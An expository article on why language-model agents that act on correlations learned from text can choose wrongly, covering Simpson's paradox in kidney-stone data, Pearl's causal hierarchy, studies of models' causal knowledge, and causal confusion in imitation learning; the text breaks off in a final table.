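# Language model agents that act on correlations learned from text

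## Association, intervention and choosing what to do

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to continue passages from an enormous body of writing. Developers also use language models as agents, which take actions through tools, code or messages and receive the results. An agent may change a server's settings, move an advertising budget or suggest a drug. Its two sources of information are what it learned in pretraining and its context, the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, data and its own earlier output.

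Most of that writing describes a world in which other people were acting. A model can learn from it which things occur together, but an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. These are different kinds of knowledge, though they agree often enough that people seldom notice the difference. Long before language models existed, statisticians studied when knowing which things occur together leads to choosing the wrong action, and their vocabulary applies here unchanged.

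### Seeing a value and setting it

Observational data are records of what happened when nobody set the variables in order to study their effects. In hospital records, the usual example, doctors chose the treatments for their own reasons. From such data one can compute P(Y | X = x), the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y under that intervention. The causal effect of X is the difference in the outcome between setting X to one value and setting it to another. Román (2026), in *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation*, illustrates the contrast between the two probabilities with two questions from a patient: what are my odds, now that I learn I have been assigned treatment A, and what are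 my odds if I undergo treatment A? Learning of the assignment also gives information about the patient, because a doctor had some reason for it.

A spurious association is a statistical link between an action and an outcome that does not come from the action causing the outcome. It often comes from a confounder, a variable that influences both and so makes them correlate beyond any effect one has on the other. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) gives the example of children who sleep with a night light and more often become shortsighted. Shortsighted parents tend to have shortsighted children and also tend to install night lights, so removing the light does not protect the child's eyesight.

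Computing the effect of an intervention requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable, showing what that variable depends on. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Park and Lee (2026) give the example of a clinic in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. A patient's age is represented by U, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if U is below 0.4. The threshold for treatment 1 is lower, but the model doesn't specify its value. If it is assumed here to be 0.3, treatment 1 is worse for some patients and better for none.

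In the clinic's records, though, treatment 1 looks better. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do (0.3 divided by 0.8). If the doctors dropped their rule and gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. An agent that chose by the recorded rates would pick treatment 1 every time, and more records would only make it more certain.

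### The kidney-stone data

The same thing happened with real patients. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones, and counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, reprint the study's counts by size of stone, and they add up:

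| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 273 of 350 (78.0%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |
| Both | 315 of 357 (88.2%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when the data are split by a third variable.

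The arithmetic is correct. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates to its left, and the weights differ. Doctors mostly used open surgery for the hard cases, so only 25% of its patients had small stones, compared with 77% of keyhole patients. The overall keyhole rate therefore mostly reflects results for small stones, which both operations usually treat successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that the reversal cannot occur if both treatments have the same mix of cases.

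The remedy is to give them the same mix by calculation. If z stands for the size of the stone, the adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula averages a treatment's success rates across the size groups, weighting each rate by that group's share of all patients, not its share of the patients who got that treatment. Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%, and large stones made up the other 49%.

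- Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Keyhole operation: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

So the estimate is about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole operation, nearly the reverse of the raw figures. (*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives 0.782 for the keyhole operation, which matches a calculation from rounded percentages.) An agent that ranked the operations by their recorded success would choose the keyhole operation for everyone and expect 83% to succeed, but only about 78% would. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe this effect in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. Once every patient gets the keyhole operation, stone size no longer decides who receives it, and the apparent advantage disappears.

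"Worse" here means worse at clearing stones. A hospital might reasonably prefer the keyhole operation on other grounds, such as cost, which Charig and colleagues put at £1,861 against £3,500 for open surgery. The numbers are also small, and the raw and adjusted gaps each have a standard error of about three percentage points. The data are therefore much more useful for showing how a reversal works than for settling a question in urology. In *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled later studies of staghorn stones, which are large and branching. They found that the keyhole operation cleared the stones in fewer patients at first, but that the final clearance rates did not differ significantly.

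### What the adjustment takes for granted

The 83% and 78% are causal effects only if stone size is the sole confounder, which the table cannot confirm. *Confounding*, a post on Léon Bottou's website, mentions that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both the choice of operation and its result. Nickerson and Brown give a condition from work by Cornfield and colleagues in 1959: a common cause can account for an association only if its own link to the outcome is at least as strong. Stone size easily meets this condition, since success rates differ by 16 points between small and large stones and by 5 between the operations. To cancel the adjusted advantage of open surgery, an unrecorded variable would have to change the success rate by more than about five points and be unevenly distributed between the operations. Surgical skill could plausibly do both, so recording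 it might reverse the ranking again.

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, removes confounding on average, including by variables nobody thought of. When the statisticians Julious and Mullee pointed out the kidney-stone reversal in 1994, they concluded that "randomised trials are therefore necessary to demonstrate any treatment effect." Román argues that this is too strong, because the adjustment formula can estimate a trial's result without running one. The formula does give the trial's result if the causal assumptions hold, but a trial is preferable when there is no good reason to believe them.

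The table with more columns isn't always the right one to trust either. Brulé keeps the kidney-stone counts but changes the story, which reverses the decision. The "small stones" group becomes patients with no infection after the operation, the other group becomes patients with one, and the choice of operation affects the risk of infection. The keyhole operation now leaves 77% of its patients free of infection, compared with 25% for open surgery, and this is part of its benefit. Adjusting for infection would leave that benefit out of the comparison. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the overall rates are the right ones to use, and the keyhole operation is better.

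Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, gives a rule for telling such stories apart. The rule uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Causal paths follow the arrows from X to Y, while any path that starts with an arrow pointing into X can carry a spurious association. It is right to adjust for a single variable Z if X does not influence Z, directly or through other variables, and Z blocks every path of the spurious kind. Stone size meets both conditions, on the assumption above, but infection fails the first. Pearl calls this rule the back-door criterion. Applying it requires already having the arrows, which come from knowing how doctors, operations and infections work. Pearl illustrates how little the data alone can decide with a study in which smokers get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again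 within every group of the same age and parental income.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Association questions ask what seeing X implies about Y, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Intervention questions ask what will happen to Y if someone does X, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a headache that went away after aspirin would have gone away without it. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that knowledge at a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, but generally not the other way round. Two simple models in Brulé's paper show why. In both, a hidden coin Z decides X, so that X always equals Z. In one model Y is 1 whenever X and Z differ, and in the other Y is always 0. Both models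 produce the same observations, because X and Z never differ unless someone intervenes. But setting X from outside makes Y equal 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second. Similarly, knowing the effect of an intervention doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions. The adjusted 83% for open surgery is an average over all patients, so it does not settle whether open surgery would have worked for a particular patient whose keyhole operation failed. How far these limits apply to a model trained on text depends on what the text contains besides observations.

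### Which choices can tell the two kinds of agent apart

We call an agent correlational if it picks the action with the best P(Y | X = x) given what it knows, and causal if it picks the action with the best P(Y | do(X = x)) given the same knowledge. These labels describe only the agent's choices, not how the model produces them.

Much of the time, the two agents make the same choice. If people who take a drug do better because of the drug, both agents give it. To see how common such agreement is, Brulé drew a million simple linear models at random, each with one confounder, and found that correlation and effect had opposite signs in about 12% of them. The exact figure depends on how the models are drawn, and Brulé warns against relying on it. Using simulations reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavlides and Perlman put the chance of a full Simpson reversal at no more than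 3%. On problems drawn the way Brulé drew them, an agent that followed the sign of the correlation would choose correctly in nearly nine cases out of ten, so a high score would be almost no evidence that it understood causes.

The most informative cases are those in which a correlational agent and a causal agent would act differently. Arizona once had the largest share of tuberculosis deaths in the United States because many patients moved there for the dry air, which helped them. A correlational agent would send patients away from Arizona, while a causal agent would send them there. The night light is associated with the outcome but has no effect on it, so a correlational agent would remove the lamp and a causal agent would leave it. There can also be an effect without an association. A good thermostat runs the furnace harder when it is colder outside, so the records show no link between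 the furnace and the indoor temperature, and an agent that relied on them would see no harm in shutting the furnace off.

The test also depends on what information is in the agent's context. If both agents are told that a patient has a large stone, they choose open surgery, because both the recorded rates for large stones and the causal effect favour it. The test then can't distinguish them. They choose differently if they aren't told the size or must choose one policy for all patients. Even then, an agent could pass by always preferring the table split into subgroups, so a careful tester would present the same counts twice, with the subgroups defined once by stone size and once by infection.

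A tester can also break an association that held in the agent's training data. In an invented example, engineers who restart a failed server always post a notice too, so in the records the notice is associated with recovery as reliably as the restart is. As long as the agent does both, nobody can tell which one it is relying on. If it is allowed to do only one, and it posts the notice and waits, that suggests it is following the association. A wrong choice is weaker evidence than it looks, since the agent may have reasoned about causes from a mistaken picture of them. A right choice is evidence that the agent chose on causal grounds only if following the association would have led to a different choice.

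## What text records about causes

Much of what people write reports the results of interventions, gives instructions, or states what causes what. A language model that reads a trial report, for example, is reading the result of an intervention. People often describe language models as trained on observational data, which is misleading about the content of the text but accurate about the process, since in pretraining a model only reads and never changes anything to see what happens.

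An agent's conclusions about a drug can depend heavily on the kind of text it reads, as an invented case with known answers shows. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does, so doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Suppose people write about this drug in different ways, and an agent reads one of the texts and believes it. The survival rates in the last column follow from the paper's equations.

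| What the agent has read | What it does | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Case records: 74% of patients on the drug survived, 32% of the others | Treats everyone | 25% |
| A headline: "Drug more than doubles survival" | Treats everyone | 25% |
| A trial report: 25% survived on the drug, 40% without it | Treats nobody | 40% |
| A guideline: give the drug only for high blood pressure | Treats patients with high blood pressure | 47% |
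| A textbook: the drug helps only resistant patients, who usually have high blood pressure | Treats patients with high blood pressure | 47% |

A next-word predictor trained on case records learns which words tend to follow which. After a sentence about giving the drug, it assigns a high probability to a sentence about recovery. This probability is P(Y | X = x), the wrong quantity for choosing a treatment. Written records also distort frequencies, because people don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen and rarely report, for example, a safe landing.

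The trial report contains a correct interventional probability, which the model can learn like any other fact. But this probability is an average, so an agent that applied it to everyone would withhold the drug from patients with high blood pressure, even though all of them would survive with the drug and only 70% would survive without it.

The guideline leads to a better result because it contains the doctors' knowledge in usable form, but it leaves out their reasons. If patients in another town had high blood pressure from salty food, the same guideline would kill many of them. An agent that had read the textbook could see why the guideline did not apply there.

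Textbooks and encyclopedias have faults too. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) points out that a model can learn from a Wikipedia article, without any measurements, that altitude affects temperature, but that it will learn false statements the same way. General statements also tend to leave out the size of an effect, which an agent needs to weigh one action against another.

A model can mistake the direction of a true causal sentence, since "A causes B" and "B causes A" contain the same words. To test a model's causal knowledge, Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and wrote each pair in five wordings, both correctly and with cause and effect swapped. An OpenAI model turned every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. To judge a new claim, they looked up the stored sentence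 with the most similar embedding. The claim that driving style influences remaining fuel matched a true sentence in four wordings, but in the wording with "causes" it matched the swapped sentence that a lack of fuel causes driving. This was a simple lookup with an old model, so it is weak evidence about how current models read, but it shows that similarity of topic is a poor guide to causal direction.

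Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use a small language model to choose experiments. They justify using one by saying that pretraining text is "largely about causal claims", but they give no count to support this.

### Correlations rewritten as causes

The headline in the table is the most misleading of these texts, because it is worded like a trial result but contains only what a case record would. Models also write such headlines. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) collected 100 abstracts, each presenting a correlation from a website of absurd coincidences as an observational finding. They asked three models to act as journalists and write a headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines by whether they asserted a cause, suggested one with a word such as "may", reported only a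 link, or made no claim.

GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as causal in 35% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22% exaggeration rate that an earlier study found in press releases written by people. All three models wrote more causal headlines when the prompt implied that the user believed in a causal link. The increase was largest for GPT-4o mini, at 17%. Even with this hint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two models did without it.

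It is hard to interpret these numbers as measures of what the models believe. One of the headlines was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", and a person asked to write a headline about that correlation might well have made the same joke. The comparison with press releases is also loose, since those reported real research. All three models are now old. Still, describing correlations in causal words matters for agents, because their earlier output becomes part of their context. If an agent summarises a correlational report in causal words and later consults only the summary, nothing in it will show that the evidence was a correlation.

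### The causal hierarchy theorem

Some people think the causal hierarchy theorem rules out causal knowledge in a system that only observes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the theorem for structural causal models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. It concerns whether any of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) ever "collapses" to a lower one. For a given model, a level collapses to a lower one if every model of the same variables that matches the given model on everything at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, perfect observational data would answer every question about effects.

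According to the theorem, the levels almost never collapse, in the technical sense that the exceptions have measure zero. A structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being one. In all the exceptions, experiments settle the counterfactual questions as well, as they do when Y copies X. Observational data never settle all the questions about interventions, because for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational distribution and different effects, as with Brulé's two models of the hidden coin.

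An assumption about how the data came about does help in getting from observations to effects. A larger sample would not, because the theorem already grants perfect knowledge of the observational distribution, and neither would more computing power. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, and much of their chapter explains how to infer effects from observations using a causal diagram. The kidney-stone calculation was an example of this, and it relied on the assumption that stone size was the only confounder. Fairly mild assumptions are sometimes enough to recover part of the diagram from the data.

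### What follows for a model that has read causal statements

The theorem applies in full to a model that has read only case records about the imaginary drug, but it doesn't limit a model that has read the trial report, because that model already has knowledge at the level of intervention. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, called this a "loop hole" because the causal assumptions that the theorem requires may be part of the observed data. They described what a model learns from such data as "correlations on top of causation".

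*Causal Parrots*, by Zečević and colleagues, makes this idea precise with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. Wealth probably explains both. In the paper's simplified version, each variable is either high or low, and a country has many laureates with probability 1/4. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, the probability is 1/2, because those countries are all rich. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its probability at 1/4. A second structural causal model has only one variable, whose value is the causal diagram of the first model. That diagram has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to laureates, but none from chocolate to laureates. Anyone who observes this variable and knows the 1/4 can work out what the intervention would do. Zečević and colleagues call the second model "meta" with respect to the first because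 observing it answers interventional questions about the first. Encyclopedias contain many variables of this kind, because they state what causes what.

A model can learn about causes from text, but it depends on the writers having known what they were talking about. The sentence "X causes Y" is only evidence that X causes Y, and the distribution of text can't by itself establish how reliable that evidence is. The model can compare sources and learn that trial reports deserve more trust than headlines, but it has to learn this from other writers or by checking claims against results.

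An agent also cannot learn from reading what nobody has written down. An agent that manages one company's servers may know a great deal about servers in general, but it may have only a log of what happened while other people were running these particular machines to tell it how they differ. The theorem then applies again, unless general knowledge fills the gap or the agent runs an experiment, a skill it might have learned from passive data.

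### Knowing causes or reciting them

The theorem therefore leaves open how much a given model has learned from the causal statements it read. Early results looked good. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) tested whether models could name which of two variables causes the other. The models reached high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs such as altitude and temperature. The collection includes measurements of each pair, from which an algorithm can try to infer the direction, but the language models saw only the variables' names.

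On a favourable reading, the models had a source of causal knowledge that purely statistical methods lack. Cooper and Velasquez cite the work as showing substantial causal reasoning. But Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot". They also doubt that the Tübingen pairs are a good test, since the collection's creators don't guarantee that every listed answer is right. One pair consists of the week in which a measurement was taken and the protein content of a cow's milk, which can be answered without any knowledge of cows because protein content can't affect the date.

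The researchers' own tests are now dated. They asked models 20 questions about causal chains (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?) and 36 about everyday physics, such as what it means if a ball rolls off a table. Another 15 questions used chains of ordinary phrases, invented words, or both. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and added GPT-4 later.

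| | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chains | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Everyday physics | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| Chains of phrases and invented words | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

The older models scored below the 75% that answering "yes" to every question about chains would have earned. Some of GPT-3's mistakes look like recitation. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, it chose the metal. When the prompt added that this is what most people say, "but in reality", it answered that they weigh the same. The added words gave no information about weight, but phrases like them often come before the solution to a trick question.

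GPT-4's results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues suspected that it had seen their chain and physics questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was online, though they could not prove it. They did not raise this suspicion about the questions with phrases and invented words. Six of those used the names Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 got all six right, while GPT-3 got none. GPT-4 can hardly have been repeating a fact about what a Quab causes. It may have learned from text how such chains work in general, but that is much closer to a person learning a rule from a book than to what "parrot" usually means.

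The researchers also asked the models about every pair of variables in six known causal diagrams, including one for the kidney-stone study. GPT-3's kidney-stone diagram was wrong by 2.2 arrows on average and GPT-4's by 2.8. If the correct diagram has three arrows (from stone size to treatment and to recovery, and from treatment to recovery), a diagram with no arrows would have been wrong by three. GPT-4 drew about 80% of all possible arrows, so it included most of the true ones but also many false ones. Small changes in wording could also change the answers. For example, GPT-3 drew a different diagram when "cause" replaced "causality".

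Part of this is due to the test itself. One diagram came from a story in which John and Mary phone if they hear a burglar alarm. The question left out the story, so GPT-4 sensibly replied that it had no information about John or Mary and could not know whether either would call.

The conjecture remains largely untested. Zečević and colleagues write that proving it would require finding the relevant causal facts in the training data and showing that repeating them was the best answer under the training objective. They consider this infeasible or nearly so, and test only whether the models answer correctly. The low scores show that the models of 2022 were poor at causal questions, but not that their correct answers were recited. Despite the paper's title, they count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the correct interventional answer, even if the answer is recited.

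It is more useful to judge an agent by whether it acts correctly than by how it reached its decision. An agent that gives the right drug because it recalls a trial helps the patient as much as one that reasons from the biology. Their results differ when the text has no answer, or only an answer for different circumstances, which is why researchers later built formal question sets around made-up variables and probabilities.

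### Knowledge of plain frequencies

All of this assumes that models have at least learned the associations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 169 tasks based on ten large data sets about the US population, covering topics such as health, income, education and crime. In 75 of the tasks, the model had to estimate the distribution of one variable given another, such as marijuana use by age. In the other 94, it had to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome given two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

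The researchers questioned the model in two ways. They asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and treated the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its estimate of the population shares. They also asked for the probability directly, as a choice among ranges of five percentage points. A score of 100 meant the model's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. A score of 0 meant it was no closer to the real one than a uniform guess or, in the 94 harder tasks, than always predicting the more common outcome.

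| Best average score among the main open-weight models | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no style questions | 22 | 17 |
| Direct questions about probability | 41 | 33 |

The first method is a questionable measure of knowledge. If most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, "no" is the best single answer, but a model that gives it with near certainty is scored as if it had estimated that no 16-year-old ever had. Results in a May 2025 version of the study by Plečko and colleagues, since revised, support this objection. On the harder tasks, asking for probabilities directly raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 13 to 33 and that of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 7 to 27, although a smaller Llama model's score fell.

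The direct scores are still low. On 63 of the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which beat the open-weight ones. A simple rule that gives every group the true national average scored 46, higher than any of the models, even though it ignores how outcomes vary with age, income or race. With web search, GPT-4.1 again scored zero on all 11 tasks where it had scored zero before. Further training on samples from the data sets improved scores only slightly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may score differently.

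Plečko and colleagues conclude that if a model has the wrong observational distribution, nothing guarantees its answers about interventions, even if its causal assumptions are correct. This applies to a model that tries to calculate effects from remembered frequencies, but not to one that remembers the result of a trial, because it can skip the calculation. Text may well be a better record of what causes what than of how common things are.

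Even when an agent has to calculate, some errors matter more than others. Suppose it has learned the correct success rates of the two kidney-stone operations for each size of stone, but uses a quarter as the share of patients with small stones, when the true share is half. It will estimate that open surgery succeeds in 78% of cases instead of 83%, and the keyhole operation in 73% instead of 78%. Both estimates are about five points too low, but the agent still ranks the operations correctly. Errors in the success rates could reverse the ranking. An agent with the hospital's figures in its context doesn't need to have learned any of these numbers, but it does need to identify stone size as the variable to adjust for.

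## Imitating experts whose reasons are missing from the data

Text contains many decisions as well as statements about causes, such as a doctor's prescription in a case note or an engineer's command in a log. A model that learns to continue such records learns to do what the writer did next. Engineers have trained machines by imitation since the 1960s, and they have measured what goes wrong when a machine learns an expert's actions but not what prompted them.

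Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded moments, where o is what the expert's sensors showed at a given moment and a is what the expert then did. This objective rewards accurate prediction whether an observation caused the expert's action or merely accompanied it. Pretraining on text has the same form, with the passage so far as o and the next word as a.

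### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car that learns to drive from camera images. One policy sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A second policy sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

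A policy trained on recorded driving can learn to brake when the brake light is on, rather than when a pedestrian is in view, and still match the driver in almost every frame. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 40 video frames, the driver brakes in exactly those frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that follows the light gets only two frames wrong. In the first frame with the pedestrian, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and in the frame after the pedestrian leaves, the light is on but the driver has stopped braking. Testing the policy on new recordings won't expose the fault, because the light shows the driver's previous action in those too.

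Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light. When a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so the policy doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car never brakes.

The association between the light and braking is spurious, because if someone wired the light to come on at random, drivers would brake no more than usual. Causal confusion, or causal misidentification, occurs when a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. Its telltale sign is that the policy performs worse when it receives more information.

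### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues looked for this symptom in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies trained without the previous action earned rewards approaching the expert's, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's recorded actions better.

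The researchers had planted the distracting input themselves, so they also reprinted a result in which nobody had. Wang and colleagues had trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without information about the car's recent path:

| | Validation perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
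| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction of the recorded actions. (Perplexity over discrete choices can't be below 1, so these figures are presumably on a logarithmic scale.) The policy with history predicted better than the one without it, but drove only 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. These results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it, because the spreads are wide, particularly for collisions, and a longer input could hurt driving for other reasons.

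Analysing the recordings failed to identify the distracting input, even on MountainCar. The two inputs that caused the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, while the distracting input, the previous action, carried 0.65. Standard methods for discovering causes check whether an input still carries information once the previous moment is known. The distracting input scored highest on this test, though all three inputs fell below 0.03 bits because each state in MountainCar follows almost exactly from the one before.

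The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose therefore requires acting. Each of n inputs either is a cause of the expert's action or isn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. They train one network to cover all of them. At each training step they draw a random string G of n ones and zeros, multiply the inputs by it so that only some remain visible, and give the network G as well. The trained network contains a policy for every candidate graph, and there are two ways to choose among them:

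- With expert queries, they collect the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the graph whose policy agrees best with the answers.
- With rewards, they run one candidate for a whole episode, record its total reward, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps or hurts. They repeat this, favouring candidates that keep the helpful inputs.

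Choosing by reward recovered most of the lost performance on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. It kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, it did as well as a policy that had never seen the planted number. Expert queries also worked on MountainCar and Hopper but were ineffective on Atari. On the first two, they needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert what to do in situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

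The method also needs inputs that represent causes and distractions separately. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input combined all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with selection by reward and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Repeating the last action

All those experiments deliberately added the same distraction, the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that it is also the most common one in practice. They expect trouble when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the last action from its observations. If a driver waits at a red light for 200 frames and then drives for 200, a policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in the frame when the light turns green, but it would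 never set off if it controlled the car.

They tested this on six simulated robots whose sensors showed joint positions but not speeds, so a policy needed at least two successive observations to judge how the robot was moving. For each robot, they measured how well a small network could predict the next action from the previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six. The prediction error for the clone was about eight times smaller on Hopper and nearly 40 times smaller on Humanoid. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move. Policies that received past observations beat policies that saw one moment at a time on five of the six robots, but they still performed well below the expert.

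To discourage the policy from copying the previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a second network as an adversary. The policy compresses its observations into a list of numbers. The adversary receives this list and the correct next action, and is trained to recover the previous action. The policy is penalised during training when the adversary succeeds. This removes information about the previous action from the list, except what the next action also reveals. The adversary and a penalty on the total information in the list together raised the average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086 (the expert got 1,780), but on Humanoid only from 565 to 671 (the expert got 4,963). With the adversary alone, the error in predicting the expert's next action on Hopper grew about tenfold, while the reward more than doubled. The method did not significantly improve policies that work from images.

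### Is it confusion or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They point out that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable, so nothing was confounded. In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible in the frame, and the driver brakes for the pedestrian whether the light is on or off. With enough frames of every combination of pedestrian and light, plain cloning would learn to ignore the light. They blame the failure on too little data or a network that can't represent the expert's policy, and say that distribution shift, to which the policy's own actions contribute, makes it worse.

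They argue that one early mistake can lead to many more, because it can leave the policy in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step along the expert's route, the expected number of errors in a task of T steps can be of order T²ε in the worst case, compared with about Tε if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that means as many as 10 expected errors instead of 0.1.

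Spencer and colleagues ran plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 expert demonstrations each. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487. They concluded that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show the failures that engineers meet in real cars.

When the learner can see everything the expert saw, the dispute is mostly about terminology. Both sides agree that the brake light and the pedestrian almost always appear together in the recordings, and that the policy's own driving then breaks this correlation. The diagnosis matters more for choosing a remedy. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets into, and they give more weight to recorded moments that the learner meets more often than the expert did. A policy that follows the brake light constantly meets pedestrians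 with the light off, so the one recorded frame of that kind would get much more weight. This can only work if the expert was sometimes in such situations. Spencer and colleagues also concede that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if something hidden from the learner had influenced the expert.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) give a numerical example of the hidden case in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which always succeeds in calm weather but fails in wind, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so the two routes succeed equally often. The expert can't detect the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The imitator doesn't know which way the expert faced. Its compass shows that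 direction correctly in calm weather and reversed in wind.

Following the compass is the best way to predict the expert's route. This prediction is right 60% of the time when the compass indicates the exposed route and 86% of the time when it indicates the sheltered one. But an imitator that follows the compass takes the exposed route at the wrong times, because in wind the compass indicates that route whenever the robot is facing the sheltered one.

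| Chance of success | Wind 1/4 of the time | Wind 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
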